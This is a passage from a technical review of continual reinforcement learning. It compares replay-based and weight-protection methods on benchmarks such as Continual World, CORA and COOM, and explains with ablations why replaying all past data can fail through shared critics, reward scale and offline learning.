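Endpoint Replay was tested on 12 Atari games against the standard buffer of 1 million transitions. With a tenth of the storage, it did better on six games, equally well on one and slightly worse on five. With a fiftieth of the storage, it beat ordinary buffers of the same size. It also did at least as well as the standard buffer on five of the 12 games, but fell a little short of it overall, although the paper's abstract describes the two as matching.

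The agent learned each game separately in all of these experiments, so the results provide no direct evidence about backward transfer. The method is also designed to imitate a large recency buffer. Its smallest Atari version keeps 10,000 recent transitions and 10,000 ten-step jumps, which together span about 110,000 steps. If the oldest jumps drop out first, data from an early task would still disappear from memory.

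The finding about isolated transitions may nevertheless matter for continual learning, since a reservoir that picks transitions one by one will often separate consecutive transitions. CLEAR and ARROW largely avoid this by storing consecutive steps together. Isele and Cosgun's reservoir did well with single transitions, perhaps because their memory contained enough similar states, in which case Panahi and colleagues note that the problem may not arise.

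### The share left for each task

Reservoir sampling gives each task space in proportion to how long it lasted, even though a short task may be as important as a long one. Isele and Cosgun trained a car on a right turn for 2,000 steps and then on a six-lane crossing for 25,000, so the right turn made up only about 7% of a uniform sample by the end. Selecting experiences for coverage kept more right-turn experiences and retained the skill better, with no loss on the crossing.

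Pathmanathan, Díaz-Rodríguez and Del Ser (2023), in *Using Curiosity for an Even Representation of Tasks*, divide the memory equally between tasks. Their agent has no task labels, so it detects a new task by looking for sudden changes in its prediction errors. It then makes room for the new task by taking an equal amount of space from every existing part of the memory. In simulated pendulum, hopping-robot and robot-arm tasks, a short first task was followed by a much longer one. The agent with equally divided memory forgot the short task least, while an ordinary reservoir favoured the long one.

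Using prediction errors to choose which individual experiences to keep was less reliable than using them to find task boundaries. Neither approach had an advantage when the environment changed slightly at every step, because there were no clear boundaries. A first-in-first-out buffer still worked best for learning a short new task after a long old one.

Dividing memory equally among tasks helps when tasks differ in length, but each task's share still shrinks as tasks accumulate. After 100 equally long tasks, ARROW's reservoir of 512 chunks has room for only about five per task. After 512 tasks the average is one, and random selection would leave more than a third of the tasks with none. *ARROW* acknowledges that, as more tasks arrive, its agent will forget those it never revisits. OER instead keeps a fixed number of samples per task, so its total memory grows with the number of tasks.

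A task's share of the training can be much larger than its share of the memory. In the robot system of Kim and colleagues, the 100 to 200 episodes kept per finished task took up only about 3% of the buffer but supplied half of the actor's training samples. If total replay is fixed, each old task gets less of it as the sequence grows. Nijjer instead keeps the number of updates per old task constant, so computation increases with every task. By the eighth task, the agent made 350 cloning updates for every 2,000 environment steps, and its performance on early tasks showed no sign of decline.

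## Benchmark comparisons of methods on long task sequences

In a benchmark comparison, researchers run many methods on the same sequence of tasks and score them the same way, whereas the experiments on buffer size and selection rules mostly changed one part of one method. Such comparisons can show how replay performs against weight protection and parameter isolation, but the results so far are inconsistent. Replaying everything ranks near last on one benchmark and near first on another.

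### Continual World

Wołczyk and colleagues built Continual World from Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. They picked ten, including hammering, closing a tap and placing an object on a shelf, that were neither too easy nor too hard to learn in a million steps. The main sequence, CW20, goes through the ten tasks twice and takes 20 million steps. The shorter CW10 goes through them once.

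All methods use SAC and a small network with four layers of 256 units. Whenever the task changes, the agent gets a new output layer, normally empties its replay buffer, and takes 10,000 random steps before following its policy again. This also happens in the second half of CW20, which repeats the tasks of the first, so each task gets two output layers. Wołczyk and colleagues tested the agent on every task every 20,000 steps and averaged the results over 20 runs.

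They compared sequential fine-tuning with seven methods. Besides EWC and PackNet, these were:

- L2, which pulls all weights towards their old values with equal strength.
- Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), which resembles EWC but rates a weight's importance by its effect on the size of the network's output.
- Variational Continual Learning (VCL), which keeps a probability distribution over the weights and penalizes departures from the old one.
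- Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM), which uses stored examples to correct each update.
- Perfect Memory, which never empties the replay buffer and trains on experience from all tasks so far.

A-GEM is a simplified form of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method. It computes the gradient g on new data and the gradient g_old on a sample of old data. If the two oppose each other, the agent replaces g with

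g − ((g · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)) × g_old

This removes the part of the step that would raise the old loss to first order.

The table gives the results on CW20. The first column is the sum of the next two, for reasons explained below.

| Method | Success just after training | Forgetting | Final performance | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| EWC | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
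| MAS | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 | −0.52 |
| VCL | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| L2 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.43 | −0.71 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.12 | −1.34 |
| A-GEM | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

PackNet's lead over EWC is too large to be chance, since the 90% confidence interval for its final performance is 0.79 to 0.82, while EWC's is 0.57 to 0.64. PackNet also outscored the best agent trained on all the tasks together, which reached 0.65. Fine-tuning scored 0.05, equivalent to solving only one task in twenty, and 0.10 on CW10, equivalent to one in ten.

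Perfect Memory did far worse than the methods that store no old experience, although it used the most storage and took the longest to train. It kept 20 million transitions, and training took 2.2 times as long as fine-tuning. A-GEM did only slightly better than fine-tuning. In further tests on CW10, Wołczyk and colleagues gave A-GEM 100,000 stored examples per task and tried a range of batch sizes, but no setting helped much.

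### Separating forgetting from learning

Perfect Memory's forgetting score of 0.07 looks like a success next to fine-tuning's 0.73. But as in the earlier three-task example, mean final performance plus mean forgetting gives the mean success just after training. For fine-tuning the sum is 0.78, and for Perfect Memory it is 0.19. Fine-tuning learned the tasks well and then lost about 94% of what it had learned. Perfect Memory learned little in the first place and still lost more than a third of it. (If a forgetting score leaves out the last of T tasks, it must first be multiplied by (T − 1)/T.)

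Perfect Memory's success rate on hammering, the first task, fell by 0.56 between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence. On the second task it fell by 0.29. From the third task on, forgetting was at most 0.07, mostly because the agent had learned very little. Its forward transfer on pushing an object to a goal was −2.92 both times the task appeared, which suggests that it never succeeded. Forward transfer can fall this low because the formula divides by the room for improvement over an agent trained only on that task. If that agent averages a success rate of 0.75, an agent that always fails scores −3.

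EWC's low average forgetting, 0.02 over 20 tasks, similarly obscures a large loss on one task. Its forgetting was 0.38 on hammering and between −0.08 and 0.09 on every other task. EWC's final performance was lower than PackNet's mostly because it learned the tasks less well, with a mean success just after training of 0.62 against PackNet's 0.80. L2, MAS and VCL retained nearly everything but learned even less well than EWC, because their penalties left too little freedom to learn new tasks.

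### Forgetting and the learning of later tasks

An agent that remembers its earlier tasks should learn related ones faster. To estimate how much faster, Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent on each of the ten tasks, then fine-tuned each agent on every task. For each task in CW20, they took the transfer score from the most helpful earlier task, and they averaged these scores to get a reference value of 0.46. No method reached half that value, although an agent could in principle exceed it by combining what it had learned from several tasks.

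Repeating the tasks did not improve forward transfer. Fine-tuning's forward transfer was 0.32 over the first ten tasks and 0.08 over the second ten, which were the same tasks. PackNet's fell from 0.21 to 0.17. This is partly because the agent starts each task with an empty replay buffer and random actions, which disrupts a policy that may already be good. Even when an agent trained on one task twice in a row, forward transfer averaged only 0.38. In a version with a single output layer, it rose to 0.58 if the agent kept its buffer and to 0.61 if it skipped the random actions.

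Wołczyk and colleagues also ran eight sequences of three tasks, A, B and C, in which A was a much better preparation for C than B was. Average forward transfer to C was 0.57 when training went straight from A to C, and 0.06 when it went from B to C. When B came between A and C, forward transfer to C was 0.40 with fine-tuning, 0.19 with PackNet and 0.08 with EWC. Fine-tuning had the highest forgetting of all the methods on the long sequences, yet it benefited most from task A here. A network can apparently lose the ability to perform a task while keeping features from it that help it learn another one.

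### Evidence on positive backward transfer

CW20 seems like a good test of whether later training can improve an earlier skill, because every task repeats. Wołczyk and colleagues found no substantial improvement of this kind. They scored each task's gain as its final success rate minus its success rate just after training on that task, or zero if the rate fell. The average gains ranged from 0.00 to 0.04.

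Even these small backward transfer scores are probably noise, because the metric counts chance gains in performance but sets losses to zero. PackNet's true backward transfer is always zero, yet it scored 0.03, close to the highest score of 0.04, which EWC, MAS and VCL shared.

However, CW20 is a weaker test of backward transfer than it appears. When a task returns in the second half of the sequence, the agent trains a new output layer for it. The score for the first visit still depends on the old output layer, so it can improve only if the shared layers, while adapting to the new one, happen to change in a way that suits the old one. Many of the tasks also left little room for improvement. For example, fine-tuning's forgetting on the task of pushing an object backwards was 0.99, so its success rate just after training must have been almost perfect.

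*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* also reports no backward transfer. Its method, CompoNet, adds a module for each new task and freezes the old modules. A new module can combine the actions that the old ones output, adjust the result or ignore it. The experiments covered the CW20 task order, ten variants of the Atari game Space Invaders and several variants of another Atari game, Freeway.

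Four of the six methods in that comparison keep each task's parameters fixed, which rules out backward transfer. Only sequential fine-tuning and a baseline that restarts from random weights for every task could have shown it, and both forgot a great deal. Their lack of backward transfer is weak evidence about methods that protect old skills while leaving the shared weights free to change.

A fairer test would use one output layer for all tasks, stop training on each task before the agent has mastered it, and report losses as well as gains. None of these comparisons meets all three conditions.

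### CORA: replay with other algorithms

*CORA* and Continual World appeared in the same year. The 2025 review *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* lists both among efforts to address the lack of standard benchmarks. The only methods the two benchmarks share are fine-tuning and EWC. In *CORA*, Powers and colleagues built their agents on IMPALA and gave them images as input, while Continual World's agents use SAC and take a dozen numbers.

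Besides the Atari, Procgen and MiniHack sequences, CORA includes CHORES, a set of household tasks in a realistic 3D simulator. In three of its sequences, the room, the type of task or the object changes from one task to the next. The agent sees a picture of the goal alongside its current view. The table gives the forgetting scores on CORA's own scale. Online EWC is a version of EWC that merges the penalties for old tasks into one.

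| Sequence | No protection | EWC | Online EWC | Progress & Compress | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 6 games | 5.6 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Procgen, 6 games | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| MiniHack, 15 tasks | 2.8 | – | – | – | 0.9 |
| CHORES, room changes | – | 1.0 | – | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| CHORES, task changes | – | −0.7 | – | −2.2 | 0.6 |
| CHORES, object changes | – | 0.1 | – | 2.0 | 5.6 |

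On the games, CLEAR ranked first or second for low forgetting. EWC's advantage on Atari did not carry over to Procgen, where EWC forgot slightly more than the unprotected agent. Powers and colleagues also tested the Procgen agents on levels they had not trained on. CLEAR generalized poorly on two of the games because it had overfitted to the training levels, which is a risk for any method that replays the same experience many times.

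The forgetting scores on CHORES, the household tasks, mean little because the agents learned a little of the first task in each sequence and almost nothing after that, except when the type of task changed. CORA divides each drop by the highest score in the run, so small fluctuations produce large forgetting scores when that score is low. CLEAR had the highest forgetting score in the table when the object changed, although it earned the highest rewards on CHORES overall. The negative scores elsewhere would normally indicate positive backward transfer. Powers and colleagues ran each sequence only three times and warn that the scores are less meaningful at such low rewards.

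### COOM: replaying everything in first-person games

*COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct contrast with Continual World. It also used SAC and tested almost the same methods. Its agents play scenarios in the shooter Doom and see the game from the player's viewpoint. In one type of sequence, the agent always has to shoot enemies, while the textures, the enemies' appearance and the obstacles change. In the other, the goal also changes, so one task may reward attacking enemies and another hiding from them. Agents train for 200,000 steps per task, and a score of 1 corresponds to a SAC agent trained on that task until it stops improving.

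Each cell below gives performance followed by forgetting, averaged over ten runs. ClonEx-SAC is a replay method that clones the old policies' actions.

| Method | Same goal, 4 tasks | Different goals, 4 tasks | Same goal, 8 tasks | Different goals, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 0.92, 0.00 | 0.87, 0.01 | 0.91, −0.01 | 0.82, −0.01 |
| ClonEx-SAC | 0.87, 0.00 | 0.86, −0.03 | 0.92, −0.03 | 0.89, 0.00 |
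| Perfect Memory | 0.89, −0.01 | 0.89, 0.02 | – | – |
| L2 | 0.71, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.00 | 0.87, −0.03 | 0.71, −0.04 |
| EWC | 0.69, 0.00 | 0.65, 0.05 | 0.76, −0.04 | 0.65, 0.05 |
| MAS | 0.55, 0.50 | 0.72, 0.24 | 0.82, 0.14 | 0.58, 0.19 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.50, 0.71 | 0.45, 0.75 | 0.44, 0.48 |
| VCL | 0.46, 0.77 | 0.40, 0.82 | 0.36, 0.73 | 0.39, 0.64 |
| A-GEM | 0.35, 0.80 | 0.42, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.86 | 0.30, 0.84 |

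Perfect Memory came second on one of the four-task sequences and first on the other. Its forward transfer was 0.30 and 0.03, so replay didn't stop it from learning new tasks, although it had in Continual World. Tomilin and colleagues give no results for it on longer sequences, so it may still fail there. But sequence length cannot fully explain the difference, because Perfect Memory's forward transfer in Continual World was already −0.68 on the second task and −0.82 on the third. Both benchmarks use SAC, so SAC alone cannot explain the difference either. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect the critic, which has to serve all the tasks at once when old experience stays in the buffer.

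Like replay, MAS and VCL changed rank between the benchmarks. They had almost no forgetting in Continual World but a lot in COOM, where VCL did worse than fine-tuning on every sequence in the table. The most consistent results across the two benchmarks were PackNet's position near the top, A-GEM's near the bottom, and EWC's between PackNet and fine-tuning.

The sum that separates learning from forgetting does not work for COOM, because Tomilin and colleagues define performance as an average over the run, while the forgetting score compares two points in time. For fine-tuning on eight tasks with the same goal, the sum would be 0.45 + (7/8) × 0.75, or about 1.1, which is higher than the maximum of 1. COOM's negative forgetting scores are no better evidence of positive backward transfer than Continual World's. The largest gain is 0.04, and PackNet appears to gain 0.01 even though it cannot improve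 on old tasks.

COOM also includes a harder sequence, with the eight different goals and scarcer rewards. PackNet scored highest on it, at 0.20, followed by ClonEx-SAC at 0.13. Fine-tuning's forgetting was only 0.10 there, again because it had learned so little.

### A fast learner and a meta learner

More recent work has moved away from the fixed Continual World sequence. *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas, 2025) introduces video-game navigation scenarios in which agents learn only from recorded data, without exploring. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) returns to learning by trial and error and tests its method, FAME, on robot tasks and games.

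FAME splits the work between two networks. The fast learner trains on the current task alone. When the task ends, a second network, the meta learner, absorbs the new skill while keeping the old ones. Sun and colleagues define forgetting as the change in the policy, weighted by how often the old policy visited each state:

forgetting = sum over s of μ_old(s) × d(π_new(·|s), π_old(·|s))

Here μ_old(s) is the share of time that the old policy spends in state s, and d measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities. Weighting states by the new policy's visits instead would miss this forgetting, because an agent that has forgotten a task may no longer go to the states that matter. If d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, minimizing forgetting over all tasks means maximizing the probability of the recorded actions from every task, which is behavioural cloning from a memory of old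 states and actions. FAME fills that memory from the last training steps on each task, when the policy is at its best, and keeps about 1% or 2% of the task's data.

Before each new task, the agent briefly tries the last fast learner, the meta learner and a random network as starting points, then begins with whichever earns the most reward. This is meant to keep old skills from interfering when the new task is very different.

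Sun and colleagues used three randomly chosen sequences of ten Meta-World robot tasks, with a million steps per task and ten runs. The first column is again the sum of the other two. For FAME, this sum describes the meta learner, assuming that both of the scores added do. FAME-KL uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and FAME-WD uses the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart two actions are.

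| Method | Success just after training | Forgetting | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAME-WD | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| FAME-KL | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| PackNet | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| New random network for each task | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Averaged critic targets | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

PackNet forgot nothing, so FAME's advantage over it comes entirely from learning the tasks better. FAME learned each task about as well as an agent starting from scratch and kept nearly all of what it learned. Its forward transfer was close to zero, so past experience did not speed up new learning much or harm it. Fine-tuning seems to have forgotten less than an agent that starts from scratch each time, but it had also learned much less, and both lost about nine tenths of their success. Averaging the critic's targets over past tasks produced the same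 misleading pattern as Perfect Memory, with little forgetting and almost no learning.

The study also tested deep Q-learning agents with a large replay buffer, on sequences of seven tasks drawn at random from three simplified Atari games. Forgetting scores, which Sun and colleagues divide by the standard deviation for each game, were 1.65 with the large buffer, 1.26 for fine-tuning and 0.72 for FAME. The large-buffer agent's final scores were close to fine-tuning's on Breakout, lower on Space Invaders and slightly higher on Freeway. With standard errors of about 0.3, the forgetting scores for the large buffer and fine-tuning are not clearly different, but storing more experience did not solve forgetting here. FAME's much smaller memory worked better, in line with the earlier results on behavioural cloning.

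### What the rankings depend on

When Wołczyk and colleagues changed the task order in Continual World, the methods' ranking stayed much the same, but the gaps between them changed. On two random orders of the ten tasks, EWC's final performance fell from 0.66 to 0.46 and 0.48, while PackNet's fell only from 0.87 to 0.82 and 0.84. The new orders were no harder for an agent without protection against forgetting, since fine-tuning's success just after training stayed between 0.82 and 0.84. EWC's forgetting barely changed, so it must have learned the tasks less well.

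One possible reason is that the researchers had tuned the methods on the test sequence. They first chose SAC's settings by running fine-tuning on CW20, then chose each method's settings to maximize its final performance on the same sequence. For EWC, this meant trying eight penalty strengths between 0.01 and 100,000. An agent that meets its tasks only once can't be tuned this way. Nolle and colleagues tested their parking agents more realistically, with settings chosen on the first task alone. The results on the two random orders don't show how much of EWC's drop is due to tuning, because Wołczyk and colleagues did not retune it for them. EWC may instead be sensitive to which task comes first.

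Repeating the test in another laboratory can change the results far more. *Self-Composing Policies* used the same task order as CW20, but with a different implementation of SAC and the second version of Meta-World, in which the agent observes 39 numbers instead of 12. PackNet's final performance was 0.24 instead of 0.80. The reference for forward transfer was −0.06 instead of 0.46, so even the most helpful earlier task tended to slow learning. On two of the ten tasks, no method learned reliably. CompoNet came first with 0.42, but its lead over an older network-growing method, at 0.41, is not meaningful because results varied so much between runs and tasks.

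The same study shows how much task labels simplify the problem. One of its baselines fine-tunes a single network, saves a copy after each task, and uses the task label to load the right copy at test time. It scored 0.37 on the robot tasks, well above PackNet, and 0.99 on Space Invaders, level with CompoNet. In Continual World, fine-tuning had a success rate of 0.78 just after training, so saving copies would have scored 0.78, almost as high as PackNet's 0.80. This requires storing 20 networks instead of one, but the networks are small. A high score with known task labels is therefore impressive only if the method uses less memory than separate copies or learns new tasks better.

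Separate output layers help in a similar way. When Wołczyk and colleagues gave the network a single output layer and a task label as input, EWC's forgetting on CW10 rose from 0.03 to 0.14, even after they retuned its penalty. PackNet's forgetting stayed near zero because it still used the label to select its weights.

The length of the task sequence also matters, because PackNet reserves 5% of the network's weights for each of CW20's 20 training periods and would have none left for a twenty-first. CW20 contains only ten different tasks, but Wołczyk and colleagues also tested the methods on 30 different tasks, across 40 runs with random task orders. PackNet scored 0.70 and EWC 0.44, while Perfect Memory and fine-tuning both scored 0.04. PackNet again knew the number of tasks in advance, so this result doesn't show how it would perform on a sequence of unknown length.

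## Ablation studies: why replaying everything can fail

Perfect Memory, which stores every past transition and trains on all of them, hardly learned anything after the first few tasks of Continual World. CLEAR also uses replay, but it prevented most forgetting on the three DMLab tasks and barely slowed learning. Perfect Memory may have failed because the current task made up too little of its training data, or because of how it trained on the old data. Ablation studies, which remove or replace one part of a method at a time, can distinguish between these explanations.

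### Perfect Memory on 100 pairs of tasks

A failure on twenty tasks is hard to trace, so Zhang and colleagues studied sequences of two. They trained SAC agents with Perfect Memory on all 100 ordered pairs of the ten Continual World tasks, including each task followed by itself. The agents trained for a million steps on each task and had a separate output layer for each one.

After training on both tasks, the average success rate was 0.87 on the first task and 0.44 on the second. Every task appears equally often in both positions, so the two averages are comparable. Success on the first task had been about 0.89 before the second began, so the agents learned the same ten tasks only half as well when they came second. In 31 pairs the agent never succeeded at the second task, and in another 25 it succeeded less than half the time.

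Forgetting was much milder. Performance on the first task fell by only 0.02 on average, although 13 of the 100 first tasks had drops of more than 0.10, and the largest drop was 0.32. Zhang and colleagues found different causes for Perfect Memory's severe difficulty in learning new tasks and its mild forgetting of old ones.

### The shared critic

To find out why the agent failed to learn new tasks, Zhang and colleagues studied one pair of tasks in which it never learned the second. They varied which networks the two tasks shared and started any separate network from random weights.

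| Actor | Critic | Success on task 1 | Success on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Separate | Shared | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Shared | Separate | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Separate | Separate | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Only the critic affected whether the agents failed on this pair of tasks. All four agents replayed all their data, so a shortage of new data cannot explain the failure. With the shared networks, the losses and the value estimates for the new task settled near zero soon after the switch. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so these estimates gave it no useful signal.

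This is a single pair, chosen to illustrate the failure. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2022) provides broader evidence, having used the same 100 pairs a year earlier. It measures forward transfer to the second task, where 0 means learning as fast as an agent that trains on that task alone. Some agents replayed the first task's data with its rewards, as in Perfect Memory. Others used behavioural cloning to preserve the old actor's action probabilities, either alone or together with the old critic's value estimates.

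| Treatment of the first task | New networks | Old networks kept |
|---|---|---|
| No replay or cloning | 0 | 0.35 |
| Cloning for the actor | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Cloning for the actor and critic | −0.56 | −0.04 |
| Replay with rewards | −0.82 | −0.59 |

The agents in the new-networks column restarted from random weights before the second task, so old weights could not have interfered with their learning. Replay still reduced their forward transfer to −0.82, which means the harm came from having to fit the old data while learning the new task. Applying cloning only to the actor did no harm, but applying it to the critic as well brought much of the harm back.

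An old critic can still be a good starting point. Without replay or cloning, keeping only the critic's weights gave a forward transfer of 0.20. Keeping only the actor's weights gave 0.06, and using the old policy to collect the first 10,000 steps of experience gave 0.09. These effects added up almost exactly to the 0.35 gained by combining all three.

The critic helped only if it could still change. When Wołczyk and colleagues froze all of its layers except the output layer, forward transfer fell to −1.29, and all 100 pairs got worse. Freezing the first two of its four hidden layers gave −0.36, while freezing the last two gave 0.07. This is surprising because networks for image recognition can often reuse their early layers on new tasks. The researchers suggest that the critic learns fairly abstract skills in its later layers and has to reconnect them to the new task's inputs.

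An actor-critic agent doesn't need its critic to perform a finished task, because only the actor chooses actions. In Continual World, Wołczyk and colleagues had therefore applied methods such as EWC only to the actor and let the critic forget. If a task returns, however, the critic has to learn it again from scratch. They also noted that replay is harder to restrict to the actor. To learn from old rewards, the actor needs a critic that can still evaluate actions in the old task.

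### Unequal reward scales

Zhang and colleagues attribute the shared critic's failure to the large gradients from old tasks that already earn high rewards. Suppose the critic's targets typically vary by 200 in the old task and by 2 in the new one, and its errors are half that size, 100 and 1. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so an old transition produces a gradient in the shared layers about 100 times as large as a new one does.

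These agents use the Adam optimizer, which adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients. This doesn't restore the balance, because the old task's large gradients mostly determine that size.

RECALL, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, puts the targets of all tasks on a similar scale. It uses PopArt, a technique that van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016 for rewards of very different sizes. Each task's output layer in the critic has its own mean μ and scale σ, and learns the normalized target

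normalized target = (y − μ) / σ

where y is the ordinary target. After each update, PopArt adjusts its running averages with a step size β between 0 and 1:

μ′ = μ + β(y − μ)

ν′ = ν + β(y² − ν)

σ′² = ν′ − μ′²

Here ν is the running average of the squared targets, and a prime marks a new value. To recover an ordinary value estimate, the agent multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ. Changing these two numbers would therefore change every estimate for the task, even if the network had learned nothing new. PopArt cancels this effect by adjusting the weights w and bias b of the last layer:

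w′ = (σ/σ′) × w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′) / σ′

For example, an output of 0.5 with a mean of 100 and a scale of 20 represents a value of 110. If the mean rises to 120 and the scale to 40, the adjusted layer outputs −0.25, which still represents 110. RECALL also trains the actor on the normalized values, so tasks with large rewards don't dominate its updates either.

To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained agents with and without normalization on eight sequences of three tasks, each repeated once. With normalization, the agent learned the first task equally well or slightly better, and the later tasks much better. This is stronger evidence about reward scale than the experiment with separate critics, because separating the critics removes every effect of sharing at once.

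The world-model agent in *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* had the same problem. It coped with moderate differences in reward scale, but when the scales differed by a factor of about 100, it learned only the task with the larger rewards. Multiplying each task's rewards by a fixed factor solved this. Someone has to choose those factors, however, and an automatic alternative made individual tasks harder to learn. PopArt finds the scale automatically, but in RECALL it needs to know which task each transition came from.

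Reward scale may also explain why replay worked on DMLab. Average rewards on its three tasks differed by roughly a factor of three at most, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the CLEAR experiments used only tasks with comparable rewards. But CLEAR also differs from Perfect Memory in its learning algorithm, its fixed share of new data and its use of cloning. A direct test would be to multiply the rewards of one DMLab task by 100, but none of these studies did this.

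### Other ways to harm a critic

Wołczyk and colleagues (2022) also show that a critic can fail for reasons other than reward scale. They took three methods that protect the actor, applied the same protection to the critic, and gradually increased its strength. The table gives the final success rate on the ten-task sequence CW10.

| Strength of critic protection | Cloning | EWC | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
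| 0 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

Strengths are not comparable across methods, so only the trend within each column is informative. Very weak critic protection made little difference, and stronger protection hurt performance in all three methods, largely by slowing learning. With cloning, forward transfer fell from 0.34 without critic protection to −0.58 at the highest strength.

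The cloning loss compares value estimates, so it grows with the size of the rewards and may have the same imbalance as replay. The L2 penalty pulls each weight towards its old value, whatever the rewards were. It did little harm at moderate strengths, but at a strength of 10,000 the success rate fell to 0.25. A critic that cannot change enough will therefore fail even without a difference in reward scale. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that TD learning is very sensitive to the bias that such protection introduces.

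A shared critic can also go wrong when its input doesn't identify the task. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) studies this problem in agents that train in several environments in parallel. Suppose the same observation has an expected return of 0.9 in an easy environment and 0.1 in a hard one. A critic that isn't told which environment it is in will learn the average, 0.5. A poor attempt with a return of 0.7 in the easy environment then exceeds the critic's estimate, so the actor learns to repeat it. A good attempt with a return of 0.3 in the hard environment falls below the estimate, so the actor learns to avoid it. Separate output layers prevent this in Continual World, but an agent needs task labels to use them.

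The advice to let the critic forget does not apply to agents without an actor. A deep Q-learning agent chooses actions directly from its value estimates, so if it forgets them, it loses the behaviour too. *Don't Forget the Critic* reports results on one set of five tasks that the agent visited repeatedly. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent scored between 149 and 327, while one that also rehearsed its old value estimates scored between 479 and 508.

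### Learning old tasks without acting in them

The shared critic explains why Perfect Memory failed to learn new tasks, but not why 13 first tasks got worse while the agent was still training on all their data. Zhang and colleagues blame offline learning, in which the agent can no longer act in the old task and so cannot correct overestimated values. The overestimates enter through the target that SAC's critic learns from:

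y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the stored next state and a′ is an action the current actor would choose there. The stored data may not contain that action. (SAC also adds a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour.) *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, likewise notes that replay makes poor use of old data when the current policy behaves very differently from the one that collected them.

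Zhang and colleagues tested this by letting the agent return to the first task while it learned the second, and training it on the fresh experience it collected there instead of stored experience. This breaks the rules of continual learning, but it shows how much the lack of interaction matters. Across the 13 pairs, the final success rate on the first task averaged 0.92 with fresh experience, compared with 0.75 with stored experience. The success rate had fallen by 0.15 on average with stored experience, but it rose by 0.04 with fresh experience, and no task lost more than 0.02.

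Part of this improvement may be chance, because Zhang and colleagues chose the 13 pairs for their high forgetting, and some would probably have done better if the runs had simply been repeated. But all 13 improved, most by a wide margin. The experiment supports the idea that offline learning caused the forgetting, but it doesn't show that overestimated values were responsible, since fresh experience could help in other ways too.

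RECALL deals with this problem by cloning. When a task ends, the agent records the trained actor's action probabilities for every stored state. During later tasks, it adds a penalty to the usual actor and critic losses:

L = L_critic + L_actor + λ × average over old states of KL(π(·|s), π_old(·|s))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current and recorded probabilities, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty keeps the actor close to its old behaviour, where the critic has data to evaluate it.

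Cloning did not solve the problem of reward scale. Without normalization, it improved performance on some of the eight sequences and reduced it on others, possibly because it left the agent even less freedom to learn. With normalization, it helped on all eight. Performance also depended on the strength of the cloning penalty, λ. On one of these sequences, the final success rate was 0.84 at λ = 0.01, 0.95 at λ = 10 and 0.88 at λ = 100. The strongest penalty reduced forward transfer from 0.36 to 0.18.

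With both parts, RECALL averaged a success rate of 0.91 on the first tasks of the 100 pairs and 0.85 on the second tasks, with forgetting of −0.02. The number of second tasks with a success rate below 0.5 fell from 56 to 4, and no first task's success rate dropped by as much as 0.10. On the twenty-task sequence CW20, RECALL reached 0.90, compared with 0.09 for Perfect Memory.

These gains over Perfect Memory come only partly from normalization and cloning. RECALL also gives each task a deeper output section in the critic, fills half of each training batch with new data, and starts each new output layer as a copy of the old one that performs best on the new task. The on-off experiment better isolates the effects of normalization and cloning because all its versions copied an old output layer this way.

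### Cloning old actions instead of replaying rewards

ClonEx-SAC, the method that Wołczyk and colleagues introduced in their 2022 study, avoids training the critic on old tasks at all. It protects old skills in three steps:

1. At the end of each task, the agent draws 10,000 random states from its replay buffer and records the trained actor's action probabilities for them.
2. It then empties the buffer, so the critic trains only on the next task.
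3. During later tasks, the actor learns from the critic as usual, with a penalty for departing from the recorded probabilities.

CLEAR clones the action probabilities recorded when each action was taken. ClonEx-SAC records them after training on the task ends, so even states from early in training are paired with the trained actor's action probabilities.

The other part of the method, best-return exploration, replaces the 10,000 random steps at the start of a new task. ClonEx-SAC first tries all the old policies on the new task, then uses the one with the highest reward to collect this early experience. The table shows the results with and without best-return exploration, averaged over ten runs.

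| Method | Final success, CW10 | Final success, CW20 | Forgetting, CW20 | Forward transfer, CW20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect Memory | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −1.32 |
| Cloning | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| ClonEx-SAC | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| PackNet | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

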